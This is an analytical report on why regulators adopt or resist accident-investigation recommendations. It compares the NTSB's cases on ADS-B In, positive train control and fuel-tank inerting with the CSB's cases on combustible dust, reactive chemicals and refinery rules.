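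That kind of request normally needs a rulemaking. The FAA has to estimate the costs and benefits of its proposal and, if the rule is significant, send it to the White House for review. The benefits include a dollar value for each death the rule should prevent. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million, so preventing one accident with 67 deaths would count for about $900 million, not counting injuries and wreckage. But the FAA also has to estimate how often such an accident would happen without the rule. If it expects one every 30 years, the benefit is about $30 million a year, and new equipment for thousands of aircraft could easily cost more.

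The last route is an act of Congress that orders the regulator to issue a rule. Congress can set the rule's content and deadline, and can decide that the benefits justify the cost. According to the NTSB, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Congress directed the FAA to carry out certain recommendations, citing them by number. The regulator still has to write the rule, and Congress can change its mind before the rule is finished.

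### ADS-B In before the collision

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) has two parts. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, altitude and speed every second. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts from other aircraft, and a cockpit display can use them to show pilots the traffic around them and sound an alert. Since January 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace, but it has never required ADS-B In.

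The NTSB has asked for ADS-B In since February 2008, when the FAA was still writing the rule on ADS-B Out, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* counts 17 requests since 2006, and AIN (2026) counts 18.

According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), Congress told the FAA in 2012 to begin a rulemaking on ADS-B In. Congress later directed the FAA to make sure that any resulting regulation had no effect, but the FAA had not issued one.

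In 2019 two air tour planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing six people. Two years later the NTSB asked the FAA to require both halves of ADS-B, with audible alerts, on all commuter and on-demand passenger flights. A separate recommendation covered air tours in busy areas. The NTSB describes the correspondence that followed:

- In July 2021 the FAA asked for a meeting to clarify what the NTSB wanted. When the NTSB tried to arrange it, FAA staff replied that they no longer needed one.
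- In May 2022 the NTSB repeated the air tour recommendation after investigating a fatal helicopter crash in Hawaii.
- In June 2023 the FAA answered that its existing ADS-B requirements were adequate and that it would not add to them.
- In October 2023 the NTSB objected that passengers on these flights have no responsibility for operating the aircraft, so the FAA's own standards called for more protection.
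- On November 6, 2024 the FAA refused again, for the same reason as before.

The Potomac collision happened 84 days after that last refusal.

### The collision and the 50 recommendations

On January 29, 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south. The controller asked the crew to switch runways, which put the jet's path across a helicopter route along the Potomac. An Army Black Hawk was flying south on that route. Its crew reported seeing the jet and asked for "visual separation", meaning that they would avoid it by eye, and the controller agreed.

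The helicopter crew then missed two important details because of radio problems. They didn't receive the word "circling", which meant that the jet was turning toward the other runway. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter route and the landing path were only 75 feet apart vertically where they overlapped, according to The Air Current.

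The jet had no ADS-B In. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reports that the helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out, partly because of an equipment failure, and that its crew had permission to fly without it. The helicopter was still transmitting through another transponder.

The NTSB (2026) simulated how an ADS-B system would have performed that night. The jet's crew would have heard an alert 59 seconds before the collision, giving the helicopter's direction, distance and descent, and another 35 seconds before. The helicopter crew would have had 48 seconds' warning, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Reuters. The simulation is good evidence that both crews would have had more time, but it can't show how they would have used it. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, claimed more than the simulation shows when he said the equipment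 would have saved all 67 lives.

The NTSB adopted its final report on January 27, 2026. It blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, and for not reviewing safety data or acting on recommendations to move helicopters away from the airport. It also cited the FAA's failure to carry out earlier NTSB recommendations, including those on ADS-B In. Of the 50 new recommendations, 33 went to the FAA, eight to the Army, five to a Pentagon board on aviation policy, three to the Department of Transportation and its inspector general, and one to RTCA, which writes technical standards for aviation.

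The NTSB (2026) went much further in Recommendation A-26-31 than in the 2021 requests. It asked the FAA to require ADS-B In, with a cockpit display and audible alerts, on every aircraft flying where ADS-B Out is mandatory. That would cover airliners and private planes as well as charter and tour flights.

### What the FAA accepted

The FAA moved quickly on the operations it controls. In March 2025, the month of the NTSB's two urgent recommendations, it permanently closed the stretch of helicopter route where the collision happened and stopped controllers from using visual separation between helicopters and airplanes within five miles of the airport. The FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* also lists new agreements that require military aircraft to broadcast ADS-B Out. Ishara reports in *100% Preventable* that an interim rule published on January 23, 2026 made the flight restrictions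 along the river permanent. The NTSB adopted its final report four days later.

The FAA's position on ADS-B In also seemed to change. At the NTSB's hearing in the summer of 2025, a senior FAA air traffic official said the agency supported requiring it on newly built aircraft and on aircraft flying where ADS-B Out is mandatory. Less than a year earlier, the FAA had rejected a narrower requirement.

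But supporting a requirement at a hearing did not commit the FAA to writing one. The NTSB sent its recommendations on February 17, 2026, and the FAA's replies appeared on May 18, the last day of the 90-day response period. An FAA spokesperson told The Air Current that the agency had already dealt with seven recommendations and planned to finish more than half by the end of 2027. The FAA wrote that it "will initiate rulemaking to address equipage and other operating requirements" for ADS-B In, and that legislation could determine the timetable or the approach.

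In September the NTSB graded 11 of the 33 replies unacceptable. It complained that the FAA had not indicated whether it would write rules requiring ADS-B In (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). This is compatible with the FAA's promise of a rulemaking about equipment, because the FAA had not committed to what the rule would require. The other 22 replies weren't necessarily successes, since a credible plan is enough for an acceptable grade.

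The Army has no legal duty to answer the NTSB, yet it agreed with seven of the eight recommendations it received, or at least with their intent. It has since checked the ADS-B Out settings on all 3,585 of its helicopters. Even so, 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations were still open in November, according to *Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says* (Daleo, 2026).

### The rival bills

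Congress had started work well before the NTSB finished its investigation. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require aircraft operators to install ADS-B equipment by the end of 2031, according to KSL's *Senate unanimously approves military helicopter safety legislation*. The bill's ADS-B In requirement covered the same airspace as the recommendation the NTSB issued two months later.

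A 2018 agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon let certain military aircraft fly without broadcasting their positions, and Congress then wrote the exemption into a defense law. The ROTOR Act would also repeal that exemption and allow exceptions only for "sensitive government missions". KSL reported that the Pentagon supported the bill in December, but Roll Call later described the military as having reservations.

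House leaders brought the ROTOR Act to a vote in February 2026 under a fast-track procedure that bars amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill failed by one vote, 264 to 133. Republicans voted 77 in favor and 132 against, and Sam Graves, the Republican chair of the House transportation committee, had objected to the bill.

Graves and other committee leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act, which addressed more of the NTSB's recommendations but often in weaker terms. Two days after the ROTOR vote, the NTSB wrote that it could not support the ALERT Act as introduced. It published a comparison with its own recommendations that shows how a bill can mention every subject in an accident report and still require little:

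- The NTSB had asked for working ADS-B In. The bill required equipment "capable" of receiving the signals, and in much of the airspace it required this only of turbine-powered civil aircraft.
- A committee would negotiate the final rule on collision technology, and the FAA would have to adopt what the committee recommended.
- The NTSB had asked for limits on how long air traffic supervisors work without a break. The bill allowed the FAA to review the matter, which it could already do.
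- The NTSB had asked for technology to warn of blocked radio transmissions, like the one the helicopter crew missed. The bill ordered a study of whether such technology was ready.

The NTSB credited the bill with carrying out several recommendations, such as limits on airline operations per 30-minute period at Reagan National. For ADS-B In, it suggested simpler text in which Congress would order the FAA to implement the recommendation, citing it by number.

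In April the House passed the ALERT Act by 396 to 10, in a version that still left the standards for ADS-B to the FAA and exempted some military aircraft. Congress left for its August recess without a compromise. Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, complained that the country was "no closer" to closing many of the gaps that had contributed to the collision.

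In October, families of the victims released an Army investigation completed in May. Its lead investigator recommended ADS-B In receivers for Army flights over heavily urban areas, and senators cited that recommendation to argue for their bill.

On November 17, 2026, the leaders of the two transportation committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on any civil aircraft that must have ADS-B Out. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the military provisions remained unsettled and that the armed services committees had joined the talks. The airline pilots' union welcomed the deal but wanted the display and alerts built into the flight deck, because it considered portable devices inadequate.

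The agreement had not become law by November 20. Cruz expected Congress to pass it before the end of the year, but Senator Jerry Moran, who chairs the aviation subcommittee, said on November 19 that he wouldn't be surprised if that didn't happen. In that case the new Congress would have to start again in January.

### Positive train control

Positive train control automatically stops or slows a train that is about to pass a red signal, take a curve too fast or enter a work zone without permission. The NTSB's campaign for it grew out of a 1969 head-on collision between two commuter trains in Darien, Connecticut, that killed four people. In 1970 the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration to study whether it could require automatic train control.

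The railroad regulator studied positive train control and allowed railroads to adopt it, but did not require it. In 2004 it told Congress that the safety benefits alone would not cover the cost. Then on September 12, 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been sending text messages. Thirty-four days later, on October 16, President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015.

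The law's quick passage after the Chatsworth crash is a little misleading, because the House had passed a rail safety bill in 2007 and the Senate had passed its own version six weeks before the crash. Both bills dealt with train control. The crash gave legislators a strong reason to finish the legislation. The NTSB did not complete its report on Chatsworth until January 2010, so the report cannot explain why the law passed.

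The regulator's own analysis shows why it had never acted alone. In its 2010 rule, it estimated that the system would cost $9.55 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years, depending on how it discounted future spending, and bring safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million. The cost was about 20 times the benefit. At the department's value of roughly $6 million a life, the system would have had to prevent about 1,600 deaths in 20 years for the lives saved to cover its cost. The NTSB counted about 300 deaths in 50 years from accidents the system could have prevented.

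Congress was entitled to make the railroads pay anyway, but the law did not make the work easier. Most railroads were far from ready as the deadline approached, and Congress extended it to 2018, with a possible two more years. In December 2017, an Amtrak train took a 30-mph curve near DuPont, Washington, at almost 80 mph, and three people died. Positive train control was not yet operating on that line. Railroads finished installing it on about 57,500 miles of track in December 2020, 12 years after the law and half a century after the first recommendation.

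### Fuel-tank inerting

On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapor in the center tank had ignited. The most likely source was a short circuit, but investigators could not be certain.

This uncertainty affected the choice of remedy. One approach was to find and remove everything that might cause a spark. The other was inerting, or filling the space above the fuel with nitrogen-enriched air so that a spark has too little oxygen to start an explosion. In December 1996, long before its final report, the NTSB asked the FAA to deal with the explosive vapor and named inerting as one way to do it.

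The FAA first addressed ignition sources, ordering manufacturers in 2001 to review their fuel tanks for them. The same year, an advisory group with strong industry representation concluded that the available inerting systems would cost far more than they were worth. But in March 2001 a Thai Airways Boeing 737 had exploded at a gate in Bangkok, killing a flight attendant, which made it harder to treat TWA 800 as a freak event.

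A simpler design then lowered the cost. Earlier systems were designed to reach the very low oxygen levels used in military aircraft, but FAA researchers found that a somewhat higher level would protect an airliner, so the system could be smaller and simpler. They built and flew one, and in 2004 the FAA announced that it would propose a rule. It issued the final rule in July 2008, 12 years after the crash. The FAA put the total cost at about $1 billion, or very roughly $100,000 to $300,000 an airplane, and gave airlines until 2017 to modify their existing fleets.

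Congress did not have to force this rule. The department valued a life at about $5.8 million in 2008, so the deaths on TWA 800 alone represented a loss of $1.3 billion. Preventing one similar explosion could roughly pay for the whole program, if that explosion would otherwise have happened early enough. The benefits of positive train control could not cover its cost under any plausible estimate.

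| | Positive train control | Fuel-tank inerting | ADS-B In |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB request | From 1970 | December 1996 | From 2008 |
| Major disaster | Chatsworth, 2008 (25 deaths) | TWA 800, 1996 (230 deaths) | Potomac, 2025 (67 deaths) |
| Binding requirement | Act of Congress, October 2008 | FAA rule, July 2008 | None by November 20, 2026 |
| Regulator's cost estimate | $9.55 billion to $13.2 billion | About $1 billion | No proposed rule yet |
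| Completion or deadline | Completed December 2020 | Deadline 2017 | End of 2031 in the Senate bill |

### The FAA's reasons

The FAA's reasons for not requiring ADS-B In changed over time. At first it agreed that the equipment contributed to safety but preferred voluntary adoption, because a rulemaking could "take several years". That is a weak reason for not starting one, especially since the FAA gave it in response to the 2021 recommendations, 13 years after the NTSB first asked. A rule begun in 2008 could have been in force long before the collision.

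The FAA later answered that the existing requirements were adequate, which was a judgment about risk. That judgment might have been defensible for small charter aircraft in quiet airspace, but it is much harder to defend around Reagan National, where the FAA had not properly reviewed its data on close encounters between helicopters and airplanes.

The FAA has preferred voluntary programs in other areas too. Pimentel's *FAA Responds to NTSB's "Most Wanted" Safety Recommendations* describes the agency offering charter operators a voluntary program for safety management systems while it considered whether a mandate was feasible. The FAA made those systems compulsory for charter operators in 2024. A voluntary program can therefore lead to a rule, but the NTSB cannot know at the time whether it will.

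Feasibility is a better reason for not yet requiring some of the other equipment the NTSB wants. The NTSB asked for a new generation of collision-avoidance systems, including a helicopter version whose technical standard RTCA had not finished. The FAA did not commit to requiring the new systems until the standards were ready. The agency can't sensibly require equipment whose specifications are unfinished, but ADS-B In already exists and some aircraft carry it.

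The FAA's letters on ADS-B In probably understate how much cost matters. Lawmakers openly raised cost and also called ADS-B In an "emerging technology", according to AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations*. A requirement for all aircraft would apply to many private owners, and fitting a display into an old cockpit costs more than including one in a new cockpit.

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave another reason in July 2026, telling Reuters that the FAA could act on ADS-B In without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. This is a sensible preference, since a statute would settle the argument over costs and only Congress can repeal the military exemption it wrote into law. But the FAA could have proposed a rule for civil aircraft while Congress argued about the Pentagon. Jason Ambrosi, the president of the pilots' union, said that Congress had to require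 the equipment because the FAA had not (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*).

### How much the recommendations contributed

The history of ADS-B In allows a rough comparison. The NTSB recommended similar equipment after the Ketchikan collision, which killed six people, and after the Potomac collision, which killed 67. The recommendations after Ketchikan met with two refusals, while the Potomac collision led to bills in both houses of Congress within 15 months. The NTSB's advice had become broader and more expensive by then, so the scale of the disaster and the pressure that followed probably explain the different response.

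That pressure was well organized. The families held events at the Capitol with senators, pilots and Homendy, and they obtained and distributed the Army's report. Moran had seven constituents on the flight, which had left from Wichita. The families' efforts kept the subject before Congress for almost two years, longer than attention to an accident usually lasts.

The recommendations influenced what Congress would require more than whether it acted. The Senate had a remedy available in 2025 because the NTSB had been describing one since 2008. When the House offered a weaker version, the NTSB's comparison gave the families and the senators a precise standard to judge it by. The November agreement on civil aircraft follows the NTSB's formula, which requires ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is required. Without the recommendations, Congress might well have settled for closing the helicopter route and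 ordering a study.

Positive train control follows a similar pattern, in which decades of advice shaped a bill and a crash then prompted Congress to pass it. Fuel-tank inerting differs because the disaster came before the NTSB's campaign, and the rule had to wait for a cheaper design. The NTSB's insistence on removing the vapor may have encouraged the FAA's researchers to look for that design, but the FAA had its own reasons to prevent another explosion, and the two influences are hard to separate.

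All three cases are famous because they were long public fights over expensive equipment. This makes them a biased sample of how recommendations work, since a manufacturer that quietly corrects a manual attracts no hearings or votes. They are more informative about expensive recommendations that a regulator resists. In two of the three, legislators acted only after many people had died in an accident of the kind the NTSB had spent years trying to prevent.

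## Chemical plant cases: regulators, states and standards bodies

In 2006 the CSB asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace safety regulator, to write a rule on explosive dust. OSHA has never written one. The CSB has had more success elsewhere. California rewrote its refinery rules after the board investigated a fire there, and two private standards bodies published new guidance within about three years of a CSB request. The EPA adopted one of the board's recommendations, but in 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw most of it.

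### The two federal rules

The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, which created the CSB, also called for two federal rules on preventing chemical accidents. OSHA's Process Safety Management standard protects workers at sites that hold more than a set amount of certain hazardous chemicals. Employers there must analyze what could go wrong, maintain critical equipment, train workers and investigate incidents. The EPA's Risk Management Program covers many of the same sites and requires similar precautions, but is meant to protect people living nearby.

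OSHA issued its standard in 1992 and has not substantially revised it since. OSHA's September 2025 regulatory agenda listed a revision among its "long-term actions", rules on which an agency expects to take no formal step within a year. The revision was still listed that way in 2026, according to ISHN's *New regulatory agenda updates OSHA standards action*.

The EPA's program has changed with each administration: the agency tightened it in 2017, loosened it in 2019 and tightened it again in 2024. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on February 24, would loosen it again. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda estimates that this would save industry $235 million to $242 million a year. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in August, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), that it expected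 a final rule before the end of the year. The EPA had not issued one by early December, so the 2024 version was still the law.

### Combustible dust

Flour, sugar, sawdust, plastic powder and many metals burn almost instantly when their fine particles are suspended in air. Inside a building or a machine, this causes an explosion. The first explosion is often small, but it shakes loose dust that has settled on beams and ledges, and that dust fuels a much larger one. Cleaning up settled dust is therefore one of the main precautions.

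Three dust explosions in North Carolina, Kentucky and Indiana killed 14 people in 2003. The CSB investigated each one and then began a national study, which it published in November 2006. The study covered 281 dust fires and explosions from 1980 to 2005, seven in ten of which injured or killed someone. In total, they killed 119 workers and injured 718 (Chemical Safety Board, 2006).

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that writes fire codes, had already published standards for controlling combustible dust. The Chemical Safety Board's *Combustible Dust Hazard Investigation* recommended that OSHA issue a binding rule based on those standards, covering hazard assessment, housekeeping, building design, explosion protection and training. The CSB also asked OSHA for several smaller measures, including inspections of high-risk industries while it wrote the rule.

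OSHA did much of the smaller work. It ran enforcement and education campaigns, and in 2012 it added combustible dust to its rule on warning workers about hazardous materials. The CSB closed that request as acceptable. But the main recommendation went nowhere, although dust kept killing people:

- **February 2008:** Explosions at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, killed 14 workers and seriously injured 36. The company had recently enclosed a conveyor belt, and sugar dust had built up inside. In April the House passed a bill ordering OSHA to write a dust rule, but the Senate never voted on it.
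- **September 2009:** OSHA had by then announced that it would write a rule. The CSB told it to "proceed expeditiously".
- **December 2010:** Metal dust exploded at AL Solutions in West Virginia, killing three workers.
- **2011:** Flash fires at the Hoeganaes metal powder plant in Tennessee killed five, and the CSB made two more recommendations to OSHA about dust.
- **July 2013:** The Chemical Safety Board graded OSHA's response to all four of its recommendations for a dust rule as unacceptable.
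- **May 2017:** Explosions at Didion Milling, a corn mill in Cambria, Wisconsin, killed five workers and injured 14.
- **Summer 2017:** OSHA abandoned the rulemaking.

OSHA cited "resource constraints and other priorities" as its reasons for dropping the rule, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) on Imperial Sugar. Resource constraints are a plausible but incomplete explanation. OSHA had a budget of $632 million in fiscal year 2024 and has to cover most of the country's private workplaces, but it can afford some new rules, so it dropped this one mostly because of its other priorities.

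A dust rule is an unattractive priority for a regulator. It would impose costs on food companies, sawmills, foundries, plastics makers and many other industries, each of which could oppose it. The deaths come a few at a time and, by the CSB's count, average between four and five a year. The Department of Transportation values a life at $13.7 million, so preventing all of these deaths would be worth about $63 million a year, before counting injuries and wrecked factories. Nobody knows whether a rule's benefits would exceed its costs, because OSHA never produced a proposal with a cost estimate.

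The duty to respond didn't help either, because it only requires OSHA to say whether it will start a rulemaking. OSHA did start one, but the law didn't require it to finish.

In December 2023 the CSB issued a new recommendation for a dust rule as part of its report on Didion. It adds requirements such as outside audits and reviews of any change to equipment. According to the board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) on Didion, it replaces four earlier recommendations. OSHA had failed to carry out those four, but the CSB now lists them as superseded, so they raise the CSB's closure rate and none counts as a refusal. This makes the record look better than it is. The new recommendation entered the list as "awaiting response".

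Companies have been more responsive than the regulator. By the middle of the last decade, recipients had carried out every recommendation from the Imperial Sugar investigation except OSHA's, according to Safety+Health's *CSB gives status report on recommendations; notes lack of combustible dust standard*. Didion at first ignored the CSB's nine recommendations, and in August 2025 the Chemical Safety Board (2025) announced that the company had carried out none of them. Didion began cooperating that month and had completed all nine by August 2026. AIHA's *Site of 2017 Combustible Dust Explosions Implements CSB Recommendations* (2026) reports that three recommendations to OSHA from the same investigation were still open.

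The Chemical Safety Board's *Combustible Dust Investigations* page lists 45 recommendations on dust, of which 17 (38%) are open. Across all subjects, 12% of the board's recommendations are open.

### Reactive chemicals

The CSB had an earlier, similar dispute with OSHA over reactive chemicals. These can be fairly safe on their own but release heat or gas violently when mixed, overheated or contaminated. The CSB found 167 serious U.S. accidents of this kind from 1980 to 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people.

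According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* on reactive hazards, the Process Safety Management standard did not apply to half of these accidents. The standard relies on a list of individual chemicals, and OSHA took the reactive ones from a 1975 NFPA document, using those with the two highest danger ratings. Such a list can't easily cover mixtures, because their danger depends on the combination, the temperature and the amounts.

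In September 2002 the CSB asked OSHA to extend the standard to dangerous combinations and conditions, and to start recording reactive accidents in a way that would show whether prevention was improving. In November 2003 OSHA declined the second request and offered outreach to industry in place of a new rule. Carolyn Merritt, then the CSB's chair, praised the outreach but told OSHA's head, John Henshaw, that the evidence still showed a need for a revised standard, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals*. The board then graded OSHA's response unacceptable, the first time it had given OSHA that grade.

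OSHA began collecting data on reactive accidents after asking the public in 2013 about possible changes to the standard. In October 2021, 19 years after requesting better records, the CSB closed that request as acceptable. OSHA has still not extended the standard, which was the other request. In December 2020 a chemical exploded in a dryer at the Optima Belle plant in West Virginia, killing one worker and causing $33.1 million in damage. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) on Optima Belle shows that in July 2023 the board repeated its 2002 recommendation to extend the standard in almost the same words. The old version is now closed as superseded.

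Hostile leadership at OSHA does not explain the whole delay. EHS Today's *Safety Board Calls OSHA's Inaction on Reactives Unacceptable* quotes Jordan Barab, then on the CSB's staff, on the board's use of the grade. Barab was OSHA's deputy head from 2009 until January 2017, and in those years OSHA finished neither the dust rule nor the revision on reactive chemicals.

### The EPA and hydrofluoric acid

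The EPA has done more of what the CSB asked, but its changes have been less secure. Some refineries make a component of gasoline using hydrofluoric acid, which can form a toxic cloud if it escapes. After the 2019 explosion at the Philadelphia refinery, the CSB asked the EPA to require these refineries to study safer technologies. The EPA put the requirement in its 2024 rule, and the CSB then closed the request, judging the EPA's response acceptable.

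The 2024 rule gave existing plants until May 2027 to comply. Under the 2026 proposal, only processes newly covered by the program would need such a study, according to Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*. Refineries already using the acid could therefore be exempted before the requirement applied to them. The proposal would also end mandatory third-party audits or limit them to sites with at least two reportable accidents in five years.

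The EPA argues that the older rules were working, because reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The decline is reasonable evidence about frequent, mostly small accidents. It is much weaker evidence about a large release of hydrofluoric acid, which is so rare that the annual count would look the same whether the risk was rising or falling. In its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the EPA also seeks to remove burdens where no "specific data" show that the current rule reduces accidents, but a requirement that has not yet taken effect cannot have produced such data.

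On May 5, 2026, the CSB's two members sent the EPA a letter calling its proposed chemical safety revisions "a significant step backward", as reported in Safety+Health's *EPA's proposed chemical safety revisions would 'hinder' good practices, safety board says*. The letter was a public comment, like those from refiners and residents. The EPA must consider significant comments but can reject them.

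### California after the Chevron fire

On August 6, 2012, a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of flammable vapor engulfed 19 employees, who escaped just before it caught fire. About 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment in the following weeks. Corrosion had thinned the pipe's wall. California's regulations did not require a formal review of this kind of damage, and the refinery's hazard analysis had missed it.

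Federal law lets a state run its own workplace safety program if it is at least as effective as OSHA's. California has one, so the CSB could ask the state for stronger rules without waiting for OSHA. It made nine recommendations to the governor and legislature, including these:

| Request to California | Issued | Closed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze whether safeguards are effective | April 2013 | May 2018 | Acceptable alternative action |
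| Review corrosion and other damage to equipment | April 2013 | May 2018 | Acceptable alternative action |
| Restructure the refinery safety rules | January 2014 | July 2021 | Acceptable alternative action |
| Fund a regulator with enough qualified inspectors | November 2014 | April 2022 | Acceptable action |
| Collect and publish safety indicators | November 2014 | March 2026 | Acceptable action |

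California's new refinery rule took effect on October 1, 2017. Refineries must review how their equipment could deteriorate and look for the root causes of serious incidents. When they find a hazard, they must consider removing it before relying on alarms or procedures to control it. They must also study how staffing, fatigue and changes in management affect safety.

The rule left out several things the CSB had wanted. It doesn't require the regulator to review each refinery's hazard analysis or carry out its own preventive audits, or require refineries to publish safety information. In its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* on the rule, the CSB accepted these gaps because the regulator can request the analyses and already has the power to audit, and because the public can obtain some information in other ways. The CSB also decided that one part of its request, a system for spotting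 when industry standards need updating, was "neither practical nor measurable".

This grade was lenient. The CSB had wanted California to require audits because it had found the state's inspections inadequate, and the power to audit had already existed before the fire. But the label "alternative action" at least shows that the state did something different from what the CSB requested, and the new rule was much stronger than the one it replaced.

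The March 2026 closure is harder to justify from the published record. The CSB had asked the state to analyze refineries' safety data, identify poor performers and publish annual reports. In *Board Action Report*, the board's acting general counsel, Messer (2026), describes revised audit checklists and a form that refineries must submit and make public every year, but mentions no annual state report or list of poor performers. Nevertheless, the two members who voted graded the response as acceptable action, without the "alternative" label.

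The CSB was one of several influences on California. Governor Jerry Brown set up a task force after the fire, and more than 2,500 people marched to the refinery gates. In *A Zombie Rulemaking Apocalypse*, Kerry Guerin, an attorney at the campaign group Communities for a Better Environment, gives most of the credit to this public pressure and the task force. The CSB's contribution is easiest to see in the rule's details, which include the damage reviews and better analysis of safeguards that it had asked for in April 2013.

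The oil industry challenged the new rules in court. According to Guerin, California settled after seven years by agreeing to propose amendments that would weaken them. The settlement did not require the state to adopt the amendments, but the industry could sue again if the state refused. The amendments were still proposals when Guerin wrote in 2025, and the CSB has submitted comments on the state environmental agency's portion.

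### Standards written by industry bodies

Private standards bodies responded fastest. On February 7, 2010, workers at Kleen Energy, a power plant under construction in Middletown, Connecticut, were cleaning new pipes by blowing natural gas through them at high pressure. The gas collected outdoors among the equipment and ignited, killing six workers and injuring at least 50.

That summer the CSB asked OSHA to ban cleaning pipes with flammable gas and asked the NFPA to write a standard against it. The NFPA published NFPA 56, which forbids the practice, in 2011. Connecticut banned it by law at power plants the same year. OSHA did not ban it, and in July 2013 the CSB graded OSHA's response unacceptable, on the same day it graded the response to the dust recommendations. The NFPA's decision was made easier because compressed air and nitrogen clean pipes just as well and are not flammable.

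The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to Chemical Processing. The dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed close to a unit that was starting up. In October 2005, before completing its final report, the CSB urgently asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association and main standards body, for guidance on where to put trailers. API published the guidance in June 2007. Moving a trailer costs little, and after 15 deaths no company wanted to defend leaving one close to a hazardous unit.

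Fatigue was harder to address. Some operators at Texas City had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. In 2007 the CSB asked API and the refinery workers' union, the United Steelworkers, to jointly write a standard limiting working hours. The union withdrew in 2009, and API published the standard without it in 2010. The employers' trade association therefore set the limits on working hours. A government rulemaking would have let the union challenge the result in court.

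### What each kind of rule can compel

A federal rule has the widest reach. OSHA and the EPA can inspect any plant their rules cover, in any state, and penalize violations. A state rule is just as binding, but only within that state. California's refinery rule, for example, does not apply to an identical refinery in Texas, which is subject to OSHA's 1992 standard.

Consensus standards can gain legal force in more than one way. Many states and cities adopt NFPA codes as law, though they choose which codes and editions. OSHA's Process Safety Management standard requires the plants it covers to show that their equipment follows recognized good engineering practice, and an inspector can use an API or NFPA document to judge whether they have done so.

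Combustible dust falls outside that standard, and the consensus standards that cover it have not worked well on their own. A CSB investigator explains in ISHN's *In wake of deadly W.Va. metal dust explosion, CSB renews call* that AL Solutions did not follow the NFPA's standard on metal dust before its fatal explosion, and that no OSHA rule enforced similar requirements. Didion had never carried out a dust hazard analysis. These cases somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the CSB doesn't investigate plants that followed the standard and stayed safe. But they show that some companies handling dangerous dust ignored guidance that had been available for years.

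Someone has to keep pressing companies to use even a successful consensus standard. In August 2026, 15 years after the NFPA published its pipe-cleaning standard, NFPA 56, the CSB reported on an explosion at U.S. Steel's coke plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania. It recommended that U.S. Steel and a contractor write cleaning procedures that follow industry guidance such as NFPA 56.

The CSB has tried to combine the two approaches for hydrofluoric acid. It asked API to strengthen its document on the acid by requiring remotely operated shutoff valves and better protection for critical controls. It also asked the EPA to inspect refineries to check that they follow the document. The CSB lists both requests as open. The EPA has given an acceptable response, but the CSB has yet to receive or assess a full answer from API. The EPA could carry out such inspections without writing a new rule, so they could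 go ahead even if it withdraws the requirement to study safer technologies.

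## Why recipients act: reputation, publicity and independence

A recipient may follow a recommendation because it trusts the analysis, because a public refusal would embarrass it, or because politicians and victims' families are pressing it. It may also fear lawsuits, higher insurance costs or lost customers. Interviews with investigators and recipients provide some evidence about trust, publicity and politics. There is much less evidence about lawsuits, and the influence of insurers and customers is only plausible.

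### Feedback without control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In Leveson's model, legislators set limits for regulators, regulators set them for companies, and managers set them for workers. Each level needs feedback on whether its limits are working. To control anything, an organization needs a goal, the power to act, an accurate picture of how the system works, and current information about it. An accident investigation can supply information and correct a mistaken picture, but it can't give a regulator new powers or the motivation to use the ones it has.

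Cedergren (2013), in *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations*, studied this process on Swedish railways. Sweden's accident investigation board sends recommendations to the railway safety authority, which follows them up with train operators and reports back about six months later. Cedergren classified the authority's feedback on 105 recommendations issued from 2004 to 2011. The authority reported completed action on 13, action under way on 45, plans on 28 and no action on 19. Nearly all the replies described the recommendation as "considered", including those that reported no action.

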